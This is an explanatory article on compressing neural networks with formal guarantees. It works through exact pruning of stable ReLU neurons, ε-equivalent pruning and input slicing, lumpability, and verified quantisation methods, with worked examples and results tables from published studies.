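A developer who verifies a network only after compressing it may find a counterexample and have to start again. Some methods avoid this by making the proof part of the compression. They remove only neurons that provably don't affect the output, or use a proof to decide how many bits each layer needs. Such pruning can preserve a network's function exactly, but it removes far fewer weights than magnitude pruning. Guaranteed quantisation can save about as much memory as ordinary quantisation, but its guarantees usually cover only small regions around chosen inputs.

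### Removing neurons without changing the function

Suppose a network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1. In a neuron that computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 3), the sum is at most 1 + 1 − 3 = −1. The neuron always outputs zero, so removing it changes nothing. Two other neurons compute

a = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + 1)

b = ReLU(2x₁ + 2x₂ + 2).

The sums for neurons a and b are at least 1 and 2, so both ReLUs always pass their inputs through, and b always equals 2a. If a neuron in the next layer uses 3a + 0.5b, the developer can replace this with 4a and delete b. This also works when b's bias isn't twice a's. If b had a bias of 1 instead of 2, it would equal 2a − 1, and the next neuron would use 4a − 0.5.

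These changes are safe only for the stated inputs. If x₁ and x₂ could reach 2, the first neuron could output 1, and removing it would change the function.

Serra, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Up Exact Neural Network Compression by ReLU Stability*, call a neuron stable if it is always off or always on for valid inputs. Their program deletes the neurons that are always off. It also merges an always-on neuron into others in the same layer if its incoming weights are a weighted sum of theirs. The smaller network is exactly equivalent to the original on all valid inputs and needs no retraining. For MNIST, the valid inputs are all images with pixel values between 0 and 1, including those that look like noise.

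### How an optimiser finds stable neurons

In the first layer, the largest and smallest possible sums are easy to calculate. Deeper layers are harder because their inputs depend on one another. Suppose x₁ lies between 0 and 1, two neurons compute h₁ = ReLU(x₁) and h₂ = ReLU(1 − x₁), and a neuron in the next layer computes ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − 1.5). Since h₁ + h₂ is always 1, the sum inside the last ReLU is always −0.5 and that neuron is always off. Bounding h₁ and h₂ separately doesn't show this, because each ranges from 0 to 1 and the resulting upper bound on the sum is 0.5.

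An optimiser can take account of this if it has the whole network as a mixed-integer linear program. For a neuron with weighted sum y and output p, the constraints are

y = p − n, 0 ≤ p ≤ Mz, 0 ≤ n ≤ M(1 − z), where z is 0 or 1.

M is larger than any value p or n can take. If z is 1, then n is 0 and the output is y. If z is 0, the output is 0 and n is the size of the negative sum.

A simple method would be to find the maximum and minimum of y separately for every neuron. Serra and colleagues save time by ruling out unstable neurons first, since two inputs are enough to show that a neuron switches:

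1. Run the training images through the network and rule out every neuron that is on for some images and off for others.
2. Have the solver look for an input that puts as many of the remaining neurons as possible into a state they have not yet been in.
3. Rule out those neurons and repeat the search.
4. Stop when the solver proves that no input can produce a new state. All the remaining neurons are stable.

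If the training images leave 50 candidates and the solver's first input switches 20 of them, only 30 remain. The solver does all this in a single run, whereas an earlier method solved separate problems for each neuron. The median speedup over that method was 83 times on MNIST and 183 times on CIFAR-10.

### How much exact compression removes

The amount removed depends heavily on training. L1 regularisation shrinks the weights by adding a penalty to the loss proportional to the sum of their absolute values. The inputs then move a neuron's sum less, so the bias is more likely to keep it on one side of zero. The table gives Serra and colleagues' averages for digit classifiers with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, each trained with five random seeds.

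| Strength of the penalty | Test accuracy | Neurons removed | Connections removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.92% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.000075 | 98.13% | 1.1% | 2% |
| 0.000125 | 98.01% | 9.2% | 17% |
| 0.0002 | 97.91% | 18% | 31% |
| 0.0003 | 97.64% | 24% | 40% |

Finding the stable neurons took about four seconds or less per network. With a penalty of 0.0002, the classifier was as accurate as one trained without a penalty, and the program could remove 31% of its connections. In larger digit classifiers, it removed about 40% of the connections without reducing accuracy. The most it removed was 56%, from a CIFAR-10 classifier, but these fully connected networks classify only roughly 40% to 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly.

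The guarantee applies to the network trained with the penalty. If a finished network was trained without it, exact compression can remove almost nothing. Retraining with the penalty would allow more compression but would also produce a different function, and exact compression does not show that the retrained network agrees with the original.

Serra and colleagues also compared their method with magnitude pruning, removing the same number of connections with each. Magnitude pruning kept an average of 18% of the connections that the solver had shown to be removable. This makes sense because magnitude pruning keeps large weights even when they lead into a neuron that never switches on and so have no effect.

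The main limit is computing time. Serra and colleagues made their digit classifiers deeper or wider until most runs exceeded three hours, which happened at around five layers of 100 neurons or two layers of 800. Restricting the valid inputs to images whose pixel values add up to between 15 and 320, as they do in real digits, shortened the typical run by 17.7%.

A much faster alternative is to skip the solver and treat a neuron as stable if it never switches state across the training images. This would classify 32% of the neurons in the MNIST networks and 42% in the CIFAR-100 networks as stable, and only about 1% of those switched state on the test images. However, this method only checks a sample of inputs, so it doesn't prove that the neurons are stable.

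### Accepting a small error

Lahav and Katz (2021), in *Pruning and Slicing Neural Networks using Formal Verification*, also remove some neurons that are not stable. They tested their method on the 45 ACAS Xu networks for avoiding aircraft collisions. Removing the stable neurons eliminated only 4.2% of neurons, or about 13 per network, probably because the designers had kept these networks small.

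The relaxed version of the method replaces a ReLU with a straight line even if the ReLU sometimes switches. If its input x lies between l and u, with l below zero and u above it, the best line is

y = ux / (u − l) + e, where e = −lu / (2(u − l)).

The line's largest possible error is also e. It is 0.25 for inputs between −1 and 1, but only about 0.005 for inputs between −0.01 and 1. The method therefore removes neurons that are almost always on or almost always off.

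| Error allowed per neuron | Neurons removed | Proven bound on the output error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.2% | 0 |
| 0.0001 | 4.2% | 0.02 |
| 0.001 | 4.6% | 2.64 |
| 0.01 | 4.9% | 525.1 |

The resulting network is ε-equivalent to the original over the whole input domain, with the last column as ε. Relaxing the criterion with an allowance of 0.01 removes only about two more neurons per network than exact removal, but raises the bound on the output error to 525.1. The bound is this large because weights in later layers can multiply a small error and the calculation assumes the worst case throughout. Lahav and Katz acknowledge that their bounds are far from tight. Even the bound of 2.64 guarantees the same advisory only where the original network's margin is above 5.28.

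They achieved much greater reductions by dividing the input domain into 32,768 boxes and simplifying a separate copy of the network for each box. A neuron that switches somewhere in the full domain may stay on or off throughout a small box. In a random sample of 50 boxes, the method removed an average of 82.5% of the neurons. Most of these (70.2% of all neurons) were stable within the box, and removing the other 12.3% provably left the network's class unchanged there. (The paper's introduction gives a lower figure, a reduction of up to 71%.)

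At run time, the device finds the box that contains the input and runs the small network for that box. This makes each decision faster but takes much more storage. If the sample is typical, the small networks together contain about 5,700 times as many neurons as the original. Preparing them is also slow because a single verification query could take up to four hours. Slicing is impractical for images because dividing each of 784 pixels into just two ranges would create 2⁷⁸⁴ boxes.

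### Lumpability

Some neurons can be merged without a solver. *Compressing neural networks via formal methods* (Ressi, Romanello and colleagues, 2024) adapts lumpability, a method for combining Markov chain states that behave alike. In a ReLU network, one neuron can replace another if the second's incoming weights and bias are the first's multiplied by the same positive number. For example, ReLU(3x₁ − 3x₂) is three times ReLU(x₁ − x₂). This holds for all real inputs, even though both neurons switch on and off.

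Finding such neurons requires only comparing weights, with no data or retraining, so the method is much faster than one that relies on a solver. But ordinary training is unlikely to produce neurons that are exact multiples of each other, so Ressi and colleagues created the redundancy themselves. They trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and reconstructs it. In one layer of 128 neurons, they kept the weights of 16 neurons and overwrote the other 112 with random combinations of those weights. They then retrained the rest of the network.

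Removing the 112 neurons cut the network from 205,856 parameters to 116,144, a reduction of 44%, without increasing its error. This confirms that the method can remove deliberately added redundancy, but it does not show how much redundancy an ordinary network contains.

The experiment also depended on keeping all the layer's weights positive. The overwritten neurons were combinations of several others, and merging them is exact only if the ReLUs don't cut off different parts of the sum. For example, if y₁ is 1 and y₂ is −1, then ReLU(y₁ + y₂) is 0, but ReLU(y₁) + ReLU(y₂) is 1. When Ressi and colleagues allowed weights of both signs, accuracy fell quickly as they removed neurons. Serra and colleagues merge such combinations safely because the solver first proves that the neurons are always active.

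### Choosing bit widths by counterexample

Quantisation rarely leaves a network's function unchanged, so guaranteed quantisation usually aims for top-1 equivalence or robustness. Matos, Bessa and colleagues (2022), in *CEG4N*, look for the smallest bit widths n₁ to n_L, one for each layer, that solve

minimise n₁ + n₂ + … + n_L, subject to class(f, x) = class(g, x) for every x in C.

The set C starts as a few sample inputs. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies the best candidates so far, proposes bit widths for which the quantised network gives every input in C the same class as the original network does. A verifier then searches a whole region of inputs for one that the two networks classify differently. If it finds one, the program adds that input to C and starts another round.

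Suppose the original network gives class A a score of x and class B a constant score of 0.4. The developer wants the networks to agree for every x from 0.6 to 1.6, where the original always chooses A. At first, C contains only x = 1.1.

| | Score of A | Score of B | Class at x = 1.1 | Class at x = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | x | 0.4 | A | A |
| 2 bits | 0.667x | 0.667 | A | B |
| 3 bits | 0.857x | 0.286 | A | A |

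The 2-bit version passes the first search because it gives the right class at 1.1. The verifier then finds the counterexample 0.8, where A scores 0.533 and B scores 0.667. After 0.8 is added to C, the next search rejects 2 bits and proposes 3. In the 3-bit version, A scores at least 0.514 throughout the region, more than B's 0.286, so the verifier proves agreement and the process ends.

In the experiments, every run that finished passed verification in the first round. The genetic algorithm therefore never received a counterexample, so the results do not show whether this feedback helps. The networks used 3 or 4 bits per layer for MNIST and 5 to 14 bits for ACAS Xu. Runs took minutes on ACAS Xu and hours on MNIST, where the verifier could handle changes to only a few chosen pixels. It timed out when all 784 pixels could vary.

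The guarantee covers a region around one sample from each class. Elsewhere, the quantised network can behave quite differently from the original. On the iris data, accuracy fell from 93.33% to 83.33% despite the proof of equivalence. Judging by these percentages, the test set had 30 flowers, so the quantised network probably made three more mistakes. On MNIST, accuracy fell by 5.28 points for one network and 1.11 for the other. With GPFQ, a quantisation method that does not check equivalence, it fell by 0.69 and 1.09 points on the same networks.

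Matos and colleagues round only the weights and biases, and the verified program still computes in double precision. The proof therefore does not cover a device that also rounds activations.

### Choosing bit widths by working backwards

Zhang, Chen and Sun (2024), in *Certified quantization strategy synthesis for neural networks*, start from the property they want to keep, such as robustness around an image. For each layer, their tool, Quadapter, calculates the property's preimage, the set of activations from which the later layers still give an acceptable output. Zhang and colleagues then choose the smallest bit width that keeps the layer's rounded activations inside this set.

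Suppose the answer is right whenever a certain activation is at least 0.3, and the activation ranges from 0.5 to 0.9 over the chosen inputs. If 4-bit rounding can shift it by up to 0.25, it could fall to 0.25, which is too low. If 5-bit rounding shifts it by at most 0.125, it stays at or above 0.375, so 5 bits are enough.

The exact preimage is hard to compute, so Quadapter uses a smaller set inside it. This is safe but can require extra bits. If the tool could establish only that activations of at least 0.4 are acceptable, it would reject 5 bits in the example and choose 6.

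The tests used MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing images, and networks with two to six hidden layers of 100 to 512 neurons. Accuracy usually fell only slightly. The guarantee covers only the chosen property and inputs, so it doesn't show that the original and quantised networks agree everywhere. But if both networks provably give the same class throughout a neighbourhood, they are top-1 equivalent there.

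### Training a quantised network for provable robustness

Quantisation-aware interval bound propagation (Lechner and colleagues, 2023) makes the proof part of training. The training program passes a range of inputs through the quantised network and calculates the range of each score. Rounding never reverses the order of two numbers, so the program only has to round the ends of each range. For example, if a neuron's sum lies between 2.3 and 3.6, its rounded value lies between 2 and 4.

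Suppose the correct class scores between 2 and 4 and a rival class scores between 1 and 3. In the worst case, the correct class scores 2 and the rival 3, so the network misclassifies the input. The loss uses these worst-case scores, so training pushes the two ranges apart. Once the correct class's lowest score is above every rival's highest, the network is provably robust around that input.

After training, each proof takes little more computation than running the network. The proof applies to the quantised network, but only around inputs where the ranges separate. It does not show that the quantised network agrees with a full-precision original. Simple ranges ignore the dependence between neurons, as in the example of h₁ and h₂. Training therefore has to favour networks for which these loose ranges are still good enough, which usually reduces accuracy on ordinary inputs somewhat.

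*ARQ* (2024), which chooses each layer's bit width with certified robustness in mind, notes that many deterministic methods have been used only on small networks and datasets. It describes randomised smoothing as the most scalable alternative. *Integer-arithmetic-only Certified Robustness for Quantized Neural Networks* (2021) reports a version of smoothing that can run on integer-only hardware and was four to five times as fast as floating-point certified methods, with comparable accuracy on two image datasets.

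Even with that speedup, smoothing is slow because the network has to classify many noisy copies of each image. If it used 1,000 copies and classified each five times as fast, one smoothed prediction would take as long as 200 ordinary predictions at the original speed.

### Whether guaranteed compression saves enough

Heuristic pruning is better than exact pruning if the only aim is a small network. Han and colleagues used heuristic pruning to remove about 89% of AlexNet's weights, while Serra and colleagues used exact pruning to remove at most 56% of the connections from much smaller networks. Without slicing, exact pruning removed only 4.2% of the neurons from the ACAS Xu networks.

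But a developer can combine exact pruning with other methods. Removing 40% of a network's connections and then reducing the rest from 32 bits to 8 cuts storage to 15% of the original, compared with 25% for quantisation alone. Any change in behaviour then comes from the quantisation. A proof about the exactly pruned network also applies to the original on the same inputs, so the developer can verify the smaller network, which is usually easier. The solver has to run only once, while the savings recur each time the network runs.

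The objection applies less to quantisation. Matos and colleagues reached bit widths that many developers would be happy to use, so the main drawbacks of their method are that its guarantee covers few inputs and that it can handle only small networks.

No results from 2025 or 2026 appear to extend exact compression to much larger networks. Even CoMPAQt, the 2025 tool that guarantees the same classifications as the original network, was tested on small networks. *When Can Depth Replace Precision?* (2026) instead describes software intended to help developers determine in advance whether a low-bit design can be accurate enough. The software calculates lower and upper limits on the design's error. If a developer can accept an error of 0.1, the design is feasible when the limits are 0.02 and 0.08, and impossible when they are 0.15 and 0.30. When the limits are 0.05 and 0.20, the design could be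 either.

The proof checker Lean has confirmed twelve of the paper's central mathematical statements. But some of the limits are estimates, so not every result from the software is a proof. The software therefore lists the assumptions behind each result and distinguishes certified answers from merely promising ones.
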